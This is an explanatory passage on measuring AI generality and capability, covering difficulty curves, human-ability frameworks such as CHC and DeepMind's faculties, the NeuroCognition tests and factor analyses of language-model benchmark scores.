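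In the object recognition data, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.92. Subjects saw a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second and then chose between clear pictures of a zebra and a dromedary. The original experimenters had compared people, macaques and six neural networks, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived difficulty from the amount and type of distortion. People came first on both capability and generality. The correlation is weak evidence that the two rise together, because there were only eight data points (one for people, one for macaques and one for each network), each combining many results, and the pictures covered a small range of difficulties. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that in such a test high capability would usually go with a steep end to the curve, and therefore with high generality, so the test's design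 may have caused the correlation.

In the same data, people and macaques always scored above 0.6 on the least distorted pictures, while none of the networks did so consistently. This simpler observation may be more informative.

The last of these experiments used 419 classifiers, programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The researchers had removed those with an accuracy below 35%, which is barely better than guessing. They first defined a flower's difficulty as the share of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to another species. γ averaged 0.75 and its correlation with capability was −0.32, so the more capable classifiers tended to be less general. They then defined difficulty as the number of conditions a decision tree had to check to identify the flower's species. The average rose to 0.84 and the correlation became slightly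 positive, at 0.11.

Changing the scale also changed which classifiers ranked first, even though the 419 programs and 150 flowers were the same. The most capable classifier was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, on the second. The most general classifier changed from a type of decision tree to a support vector machine.

### Do more capable agents become less general?

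Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced the idea of a general factor in intelligence, thought that the factor mattered less in abler people. When he split a group of test takers by ability, the average correlation between scores on different tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the group of normal ability. He compared this pattern to diminishing returns in economics, where adding more of one input helps less and less, and it became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If something similar held for machines, more powerful systems would owe more of their success to specialized skills.

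Later studies replicated the finding many times, but its meaning is disputed. One objection is that able people find ordinary test questions too easy to need much general reasoning. When Fogarty and Stankov gave the abler group harder problems in 1995, the effect reversed, and the abler group had the higher correlations. Arthur Jensen pointed to a statistical cause. Scores in the abler groups generally varied less, which leaves less variation for a general factor to explain.

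Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in two populations of artificial agents: the programs in a 2015 competition for general video game playing, and small programs running in cellular automata, which are simple worlds where rows of cells change according to a fixed rule. The cellular worlds have the advantage that a researcher can generate all tasks and agents up to a certain size, whereas competition organisers pick games they find interesting. The law did not appear in either population, and the data did not clearly support the opposite law, under which results on different tasks would correlate more strongly among more capable agents.

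The 2021 experiments tested a different version of the law by checking whether agents with higher capability had lower γ. The correlations between capability and γ were positive or close to zero, except for the iris classifiers on the first of their two scales and a weak correlation of −0.17 for programs playing Atari games. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the law. That conclusion is fair for the law as they restate it, but Spearman's own claim was about how test scores vary together within a group, and γ describes one agent at a time. A group can show strong correlations between tests even if a few of its members are very uneven.

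The restated version is more useful for designing machines. It suggests that builders don't have to give up dependable performance on easy tasks to reach harder ones, though the evidence comes from small and mostly old systems.

### What happens when the difficulty scale changes

The iris classifiers changed places because the two scales ordered the flowers differently. Capability can change even if the order stays the same, because stretching part of the scale changes the area under the curve, as Hernández-Orallo noted in the 2018 draft. Suppose a second examiner agrees on the order of difficulty but thinks the easier half of the tasks differ widely in difficulty and the harder half only slightly. The easier half then runs from 0 to 8 and the harder half from 8 to 10. A third examiner takes the opposite view and fits the easier half between 0 and 2.

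| Agent | Original scale | Easier half stretched to 0–8 | Easier half squeezed to 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ψ = 4, γ = 1 | Ψ = 6.4, γ = 1 | Ψ = 1.6, γ = 1 |
| B | Ψ = 6, γ = 0 | Ψ = 6, γ = 0 | Ψ = 6, γ = 0 |
| C | Ψ = 6, γ = 0.625 | Ψ = 7.8, γ = 0.56 | Ψ = 4.2, γ = 0.39 |
| Reference person | Ψ = 8, γ = 1 | Ψ = 9.2, γ = 1 | Ψ = 6.8, γ = 1 |

A has half the reference person's capability on the original scale, 24% on the squeezed scale and 70% on the stretched scale, where it also overtakes B. Statements such as "half as capable as a person" therefore mean little unless there is a reason to think that a unit of difficulty represents the same amount across the whole scale. Rescaling affects generality less at the extremes, because it preserves perfect steps and flat curves, but intermediate values can still change a lot.

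For example, many tests of AI agents rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. On such a test, a model might complete every task of up to one hour and half of those between one and eight hours. Its γ would be 0.22 if difficulty is the number of minutes, but 0.80 if each doubling of the time, starting from one minute, adds one unit of difficulty. Neither scale is wrong, but doublings are probably the better choice, since doubling a two-minute task surely matters more than adding two minutes to a day's work.

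γ also depends on the test's range of difficulty. Adding ten units of trivial tasks that everyone solves raises B's γ from 0 to 0.625, the value C had before the addition. Adding impossible tasks raises it too. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including both kinds, so that every curve can start at full success and fall to zero. That is sensible, but values of γ are still comparable only between agents tested over the same range.

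Even with a well-chosen range, a low γ can mean either that the agent is uneven or that the scale does not describe what makes the tasks hard. For example, ten rats in an odour memory test had an average γ of 0.28. In each trial a rat had to tell a new smell from one it had met before, and difficulty was the number of smells so far, up to 72. Most of the curves of success against difficulty were nearly flat. The rats may have been erratic, but it seems more likely that the number of smells was a poor guide to difficulty. The researchers who ran the test had suggested that it might not measure working memory as it does in people.

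Researchers can define a task's difficulty by properties of the task itself, or by how hard it is for people or for other systems. A scale based on the task's properties, such as the complexity of a letter series, doesn't change when somebody tests a new system. But it is hard to find a scale of this kind that covers tasks as different as translation and plumbing.

Human results can put very different tasks on one scale, but Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe problems with this approach in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission. The scale depends on which people take the test, and confirming directly that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would require testing about 100,000 people. They suggest extrapolating from easier problems or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. A human scale can also make a machine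 look erratic when it isn't, because some tasks that are hard for people, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers, are trivial for a calculator.

The easiest way to measure a task's difficulty is to count how many other systems fail it, but this is partly circular. If hard tasks are defined as those that most agents fail, then most agents will do better on the easy ones, and γ will be high. The published averages are consistent with this. Where difficulty came from the results of other subjects, they lie between 0.73 and 0.91, with one exception, while for the mazes, letter series, pictures and odours they lie between 0.28 and 0.54. (The exception is a 2015 chess tournament listed with an average of 0.41. This is probably a copying error, since both of its figures are identical to those for the letter series and the text describes its generality as higher than that of the 2005 tournament.)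 Such a scale also depends on which systems are in the sample, so adding fifty copies of a very unusual program would make the ordinary programs look unusual.

### Applying the method to language models

Dhar and colleagues adopted the agent characteristic curve for language models in 2025. They too define generality as 1/S, but they changed the formula for the spread, S. Theirs measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, so a perfect step no longer has a spread of zero. On the scale from 0 to 10, the reference person's generality becomes 0.153, lower than C's 0.157, although C fails tasks at every level and the person fails none below 8. An agent that solves only the tasks between 9 and 10 gets 3.46, the highest value of all, whereas its γ under the 2021 definition is −1. The revised formula gives higher values to agents whose successes lie close together,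 at any difficulty, so it can't serve as a measure of generality.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also uses curves, but plots the success of 15 language models against 18 separate demands that a task can make instead of a single axis. Burden and colleagues use similar curves to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, whose definition requires "significant generality". Their study does not use γ, although Hernández-Orallo is one of its four authors. It obtains a capability score in each of four areas, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and then either averages the scores or counts how many pass a threshold. This method is simpler to explain to a regulator, and it checks for neglected areas. But a model becomes more general under these rules whenever its scores rise enough, so the method recombines generality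 and capability, which the 2021 paper had separated.

The closest recent work to a test of separation, *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does not use γ either. It tests whether newer models have the same curve as older ones, moved towards harder tasks, or a curve with a different shape. It first uses data from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks rated by human completion time. Success on tasks of more than four hours rose by 0.3 percentage points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and by 21 points a year afterwards. For tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, the rate went from 6 to 37 points a year, while progress on tasks of under a minute stopped.

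Most of this apparent change in the curve's shape also appears in a simple model in which each system has one ability, each task has one difficulty, and success depends only on the gap between them. Every system's curve then has the same slope, and progress moves the whole curve to the right. The simple model predicts a rise of 39 points a year for the 15-to-60-minute tasks, close to the actual figure. Success rates on the shortest tasks had little room left to rise, and systems had only just begun to succeed at the longer ones. For tasks of more than four hours, the simple model predicts a rise of 13 points a year, but the actual rise was 21. Newer AI models usually ran in newer harnesses, so the METR data can't show whether the extra progress came from the models or from the software around them.

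Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer without a harness. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard independently of the models. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used that estimate to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted 18%.

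A gain on hard problems alone raises capability and lowers generality. Across all the models, the success rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. If the three levels are equally wide, those rates give a γ of 0.58. Raising only the rate on hard problems to 25% increases the area under the curve but reduces γ to 0.52, because more of the successes are now on hard problems while the failures on easy ones remain. The drop is small, and the calculation holds the easy and medium rates fixed, whereas the newer models also improved on those problems. The extra gain on hard problems also varies by company. Leaving out OpenAI's 18 models shrinks the estimated extra gain by two thirds, and the data are not enough to establish that it would hold for a new family of models.

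## How do models score on tests of the abilities people have?

A difficulty curve is evidence of breadth only if the test covers many kinds of task, and the method doesn't specify which kinds to include. Psychologists have worked on that problem for about a century, because designing an intelligence test requires deciding which abilities to measure. Two groups of AI researchers have recently built on their work. Each group listed ten human abilities and proposed testing machines on all of them.

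### Where the list of abilities comes from

The best-known list is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill built up over time. He and Horn developed the distinction in the 1960s, and Carroll published a large survey of human abilities in 1993. The combined theory is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top and broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing, below it. Each broad ability divides into narrow ones, such as remembering which name goes with which face.

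Psychologists found these groups by giving many tests to many people and using a technique called factor analysis to look for tests on which the same people did well. If people who are good at recalling a list of words are usually good at recalling a story too, but no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the two recall tests probably draw on a common ability. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians now use follow CHC, though psychologists still argue about parts of it.

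Factor analysis works from differences between people, so it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Nearly all sighted adults can tell whether a cup is in front of a plate or behind it, so their scores on a test of this would barely differ, and factor analysis would be unlikely to pick out the ability, even though a machine might lack it. CHC is a good starting point for a list of abilities on which to compare machines with people, but it may therefore be incomplete.

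### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC into a scoring scheme for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The scheme covers ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a system that can do everything on the list gets an "AGI score" of 100%. It leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and it isn't meant to predict which jobs a system could take over.

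They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say which continent desertification threatens most | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
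| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
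| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from tasks with images or sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Reasoning added seven points and mathematics added six.

Each ability is divided into parts with fixed weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4%, deduction and theory of mind (working out what someone else knows or believes) 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. GPT-5 got half the marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

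There is no official set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and a person judges whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This approach makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and they also advise graders to reword questions. But they acknowledge that two graders can reach different totals. The marks are also coarse. Both models got zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts), so the table can't show whether GPT-5 invents fewer.

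The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. To earn these marks, a system has to use something it learned earlier, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or an accounting format its user explained this week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia and think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI. Engineers often compensate by putting long records of earlier work into the model's context. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of a strength to make up for a weakness a "capability contortion". They think it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated material.

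A person with amnesia who kept a careful diary could pass some of these tasks too. A model's file of notes is outside help if the test is meant to measure the model itself, but it should count if the test is meant to measure the product people use. As the first section explained, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. By that standard, a model with a good note-taking harness might gain some of the missing 10%.

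Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their test to people. They explain that 100% means mastering everything on it, which takes more than a degree. Their sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A good lawyer who had forgotten her calculus would lose marks, and most graduates would probably lose quite a few. Since nobody knows what a typical educated adult would score, GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of such an adult's breadth.

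Official scores for newer models are also missing. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table describes AI as it was in 2025. Rankings on a single scale are easier to find. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* puts Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) joint first with 145, up from a top score of 135 a year earlier. If these are IQ points, as they appear to be, 145 is three standard deviations above the human average and ahead of more than 99.8% of people. This is weak evidence of breadth, since IQ tests don't test whether a model can remember a conversation from a week earlier.

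### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, whose framework appeared in March 2026, think that earlier schemes, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack a proper comparison with people. They too propose ten abilities, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- Perception is taking in and processing information from the environment.
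- Generation is producing output, such as speech, text or movement.
- Attention is focusing on what matters.
- Learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it.
- Executive functions include planning, suppressing impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

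The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as psychological testing, so their list differs from the CHC-based one. It doesn't treat mathematics and general knowledge, which make up a fifth of the AGI score, as separate faculties, and it puts all factual knowledge under memory. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed alongside the faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues don't include metacognition among their ten abilities, although the points they give for avoiding hallucinations are related to it.

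An independent third party should audit the private tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because the format itself can raise or lower scores. Some tasks should be easy for people, since machines sometimes fail those, and others should challenge the most able people. The system's *cognitive profile* is its set of percentiles in the ten faculties, measured against the sample of adults described in the first section.

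Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the people sampled, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost all of them.

Few people are above the median in every faculty, because different people make up the lower half for each one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the proportion would be one in eleven. In either case, most of the human sample would have the "significant weaknesses" of the first profile. How far a system falls below the median matters much more than whether it does, since a system at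 the 45th percentile for attention is unremarkable while one at the first percentile for learning is seriously limited.

All the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues could not measure real systems because several of the faculties had no good tests.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests for the five faculties where they saw the greatest need: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and the prizes totalled $200,000.

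One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at the company Eros. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), the researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. A model can report doubt correctly and then answer anyway, which is dangerous if, say, a hospital relies on it. The announcement doesn't include the models' scores.

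A prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple games. One of its two designers, zxsimon, says in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that the idea grew out of an attempt to test metacognition with bets. Asking a model how sure it is may produce a number that has no effect on what the model does next, a problem that bets avoid. If a right answer wins one point, a wrong one loses three and a pass scores zero, a player maximising points should answer only when more than 75% sure.

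In Turn Bench's farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that gathers them automatically. The goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. The battle games resemble a Pokémon fight in which the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures until about turn 13. By then the rules had reversed, and it did not explore again.

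The five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. That is enough to show that something is wrong with the models' play, but five people are too few to produce the percentiles that a cognitive profile needs. zxsimon also points out that changing the prompt can change a model's score, so any result reflects both what the model can do and how well the tester drew it out. zxsimon adds that decades of research link people's test results to success at work, but very little research has looked for such a link in language models.

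Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as 544 prompts that test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. Kelly and colleagues, who wrote the exam, tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of each question.

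### Above or below "human level"

"Human level" can mean the level of an average adult, an expert, the best person in a group or the whole group working together. Figures from a recent experiment show how much the choice matters. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three psychological tests for language models and called the result NeuroCognition. One is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid intelligence in which the test taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing and has to work out what it is.

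A text version used strings of characters instead of pictures and gave eight answers to choose from. GPT-5 got 54% right. Nine people averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points.

| Comparison | Human score | GPT-5, at 54% |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the nine people | 43% | Above human level |
| The best of nine such people (estimate) | About 68% | Below human level |
| All nine together, if one correct answer is enough (estimate) | Up to 99% | Far below human level |

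The estimate for the best person assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The estimate for the group assumes that each person has a 43% chance of solving each puzzle, independently of the other people. Some puzzles are probably too hard for nearly everyone, so the group's real figure would be lower. Even GPT-5's lead over the average is uncertain, because with only nine people a gap of 11 points could be due to chance.

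Some published baselines are based on groups of people rather than individuals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a human study showing that people can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, without prior training. This is good evidence that the tasks are fair, but it doesn't show that any one person can solve them all. A machine that solved 80% might therefore outscore every individual in the study and still appear to fall short of "humans".

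Using experts as the standard creates a similar problem when a test covers many abilities. No single person could match an accountant at arithmetic, a proofreader at spelling and a drummer at rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by testing what well-educated individuals often know, and they explicitly reject the combined knowledge of all such people as a standard. For someone deciding whether to replace an accountant with a system, though, the right comparison is the accountant alone.

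The last choice is how much help people get. In NeuroCognition's test of spatial working memory, tokens are hidden in boxes, and the player opens one box at a time, trying not to reopen boxes known to be empty. Eleven people scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. Language models always got the record, since they would otherwise have no access to their earlier moves. A model that scored 0.94 would be above the human average without the record and below the human average with it.

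The comparison with the record is a fairer way to judge who plays better under the same conditions, and it follows Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and machines should have the same tools. But with the record in view, the test hardly measures memory. On average, the record removed about four fifths of what people lost through mistakes and unfinished games, so most of their difficulty was in remembering.

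### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A test is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Repeating a list of digits tests memory in people, who have to hold the digits in their heads. A language model has the list in its context and can copy it, so a perfect score is weak evidence that it can remember anything. Other tests that psychologists designed for people could have the same problem.

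Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, takes this objection furthest. Reddy regards applying CHC to language models as a category error, like judging a river's athletic ability by its speed. In the experiment behind this claim, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered questions on four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. Reddy marked every answer twice, once by accepting only an exact match to the expected text and once by having a second language model judge whether the answer was right, whatever its wording. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175.

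A low correlation between two ways of marking is a problem with the marking. If the expected answer is "Paris", exact matching rejects "The capital of France is Paris." An examiner would accept that sentence, or ask for a single word next time, but wouldn't conclude that geography tests are meaningless for the candidate.

On the knowledge questions, every model's answers matched the expected text 100% of the time, yet the judge accepted only 25% to 62% of them. The abstract gives this perfect score but also describes accuracy on the same questions as close to zero. The most likely explanation is an error in the scoring software, since an answer identical to the right one can hardly be wrong. Reddy calculates that the probability of eight models all getting perfect scores by luck is about 10^−120, and treats this as a refutation of the whole framework. The calculation does rule out luck, but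 a software error would also produce perfect scores.

The study's IQ scores also conflict with the judge's marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 121 and GPT-5 scored 100, although the judge gave GPT-5 higher marks for all four abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash's IQ score drops to 81 under a second method of calculation.

Reddy's theoretical argument doesn't depend on these numbers. People have small working memories, forget things and learn through their bodies, whereas a language model processes a long text in parallel and has no body. These differences are real, but they don't prevent us from comparing scores on the same test. They matter when we infer other abilities from those scores. Similarly, timing a horse and a car over a mile shows which is faster, even though they move in completely different ways, but it doesn't show whether the car can jump a fence.

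Burnell and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they say that their faculties concern what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. This is a good reply as long as a score stands only for success on tasks like those in the test. But Hendrycks and colleagues aim to find out whether machines have the underlying abilities that CHC describes in people. To support a claim that they do, Hendrycks and colleagues would need evidence that machines that do well on one test of an ability also tend to do well on other tests of it.

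### What the NeuroCognition tests found

In NeuroCognition, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on text and image versions of all three tests. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions, but models generally did worse on the image versions. People, however, did better with pictures on the matrices. The nine people scored 43% on the multiple-choice text version, while an earlier study found an average of 81% on the picture version.

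The text and picture versions of the test may not both measure fluid intelligence. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that they do because fluid intelligence, by definition, doesn't depend on the format, but defining the ability this way doesn't ensure that both versions measure it. People may have struggled with the text version because reading rows of symbols is laborious, and the models may have struggled with the picture version because they misread the images.

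The answer format also affects models' scores. People's average barely changed, from 43% to 44%, when they had to write out the missing string instead of choosing from eight options. With the same change, GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%. A test that ranks two models in opposite orders depending on the answer format isn't yet measuring a stable ability. However, Claude Sonnet 4 took the test with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have contributed to the reversal.

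In the boxes test, several models scored close to zero on the hard 12-box image version, even with a full record of their moves. People scored 0.88 on that version from memory alone. The results don't fully support Haznitrama and colleagues' conclusion that people find it hard to remember information, whereas models find it hard to work with information they already have. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the images came with a text description, although the description added no information. One would expect this if GPT-5 had been misreading the images, and a model that misreads which boxes are open will also reopen empty ones. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam.

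The third test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is the current rule, and is told only whether each match is right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The models did best on this test, and more of them reached the human range than on the other two. When the weaker models failed with images, they had mostly found the rule already, but then either drifted away from it or went back to one they had already seen was wrong.

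Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for adaptation, and their example of that ability is the same card test. The two groups may have used different versions of the test, and Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a mode that sets reasoning time automatically. Still, someone who knew only one of these results could misjudge whether current models can adapt to a changed rule.

Scores also varied a good deal between repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version of the boxes test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs, so a single run could have shown near failure or respectable success.

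Haznitrama and colleagues then compared which versions of the tests were harder for people and for each model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had rank correlations with people of 0.72 and 0.79, close to the typical agreement of 0.79 between two people. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below, so they tended to do relatively better on the versions people found harder. This supports the validity objection better than anything in Reddy's data, because it suggests that the same test is difficult for different reasons in people and in most models. It also limits the objection, since two models did resemble people. Ten models are too few to show whether the resemblance comes with greater capability.

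The most direct way to check a test's validity is to see whether its scores predict results on other tasks that should need the same ability. Haznitrama and colleagues compared each test with one such task. Scores on the picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which also requires finding abstract visual rules, but only six models had results on both. The boxes test correlated at 0.43 with answering questions about long texts, and the card test at 0.24 with coping when a conversation switches to a different task. With ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance. The picture matrices may therefore measure something in models that extends beyond the test, but this has not been shown for the other two tests.

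## Do abilities rise together in models as they do in people?

Among the six models with results on both tests, those that did well on the picture matrices also tended to do well on ARC-AGI-2. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported a similar pattern in people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on nearly all the others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all the scores in a battery a *positive manifold*. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying ability, which he called g.

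A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across a group of test takers. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on history, 10, 20 and 30 on mathematics, and 0, 5 and 10 on map reading. The tests correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for every difference between the models, yet all three score poorly on map reading. The strength of a general factor therefore can't show how general a particular model is, which is what γ is meant to measure.

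A single model's generality is easy to confuse with the correlation between benchmarks across models. A single model has only a list of scores, so calculating a correlation takes several models. Yet Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that the claim that a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about its matrix of benchmark correlations.

### How to extract a general factor

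*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the correlations between 12 tests across 591 models. Four of the tests are enough to show the method. In one, the model has to identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a reluctant dog. The other three cover European history, arithmetic word problems and school mathematics.

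| | Everyday scenes | History | Word problems | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| History | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.67 |
| School maths | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1 |

Suppose every test score is a mixture of one general ability and something specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the general ability. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

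This lets us calculate the loadings of the first three tests from their correlations. For history, multiplying the two correlations that involve it and dividing by the one that doesn't gives 0.79 × 0.68 / 0.58 = 0.93. The other two loadings cancel out, so this is the square of history's loading, and the loading itself is 0.96. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.82 for everyday scenes and 0.71 for word problems. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the general factor explains. The squares are 0.93, 0.67 and 0.50, so the factor explains 70% of the variance on average.

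The fourth test lets us check whether one factor is enough. School maths correlates at 0.64 with history and 0.54 with everyday scenes, and both figures imply a loading of about 0.66. If one factor were enough, school maths would correlate with word problems at 0.66 × 0.71 = 0.47, but the actual correlation is 0.67. The two mathematics tests share something that the general factor doesn't capture. Psychologists call this a *group factor*, and the broad abilities in CHC theory are examples.

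With more tests, software finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations. Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This method doesn't separate out the variation specific to each test, so its percentages are higher. If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, a general factor explains 50% of the variance and the first principal component explains 62.5%. Even with four unrelated tests, the first component would explain 25%.

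### The factor studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac took their data in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-copies. All the correlations between test scores were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

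The expected model, with four group factors from CHC theory, gave impossible negative variances. The final model has a general factor and one group factor for reading and knowledge combined.

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Half of them had more than about 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so luck and lapses of attention had little effect on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. Nine of the 12 came from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none covered spatial ability, memory or speed. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness may not be the full explanation.

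Haznitrama and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with results for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They again found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Some studies have found one dominant factor, but a 2023 analysis of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and others found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning (described in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). With so few models, though, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

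Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analyses use 22 models on four benchmarks or 19 models on five. The four benchmarks cover general knowledge, word problems, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
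|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest when every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. It then weakened as companies specialised and began to release models trained to reason at length.

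The last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. Its first component of 64% is also close to what chance would produce, since four models taking four unrelated tests would typically give a first component of about 60% through accidental correlations. The figure therefore can't show whether the general factor had weakened, disappeared or barely changed.

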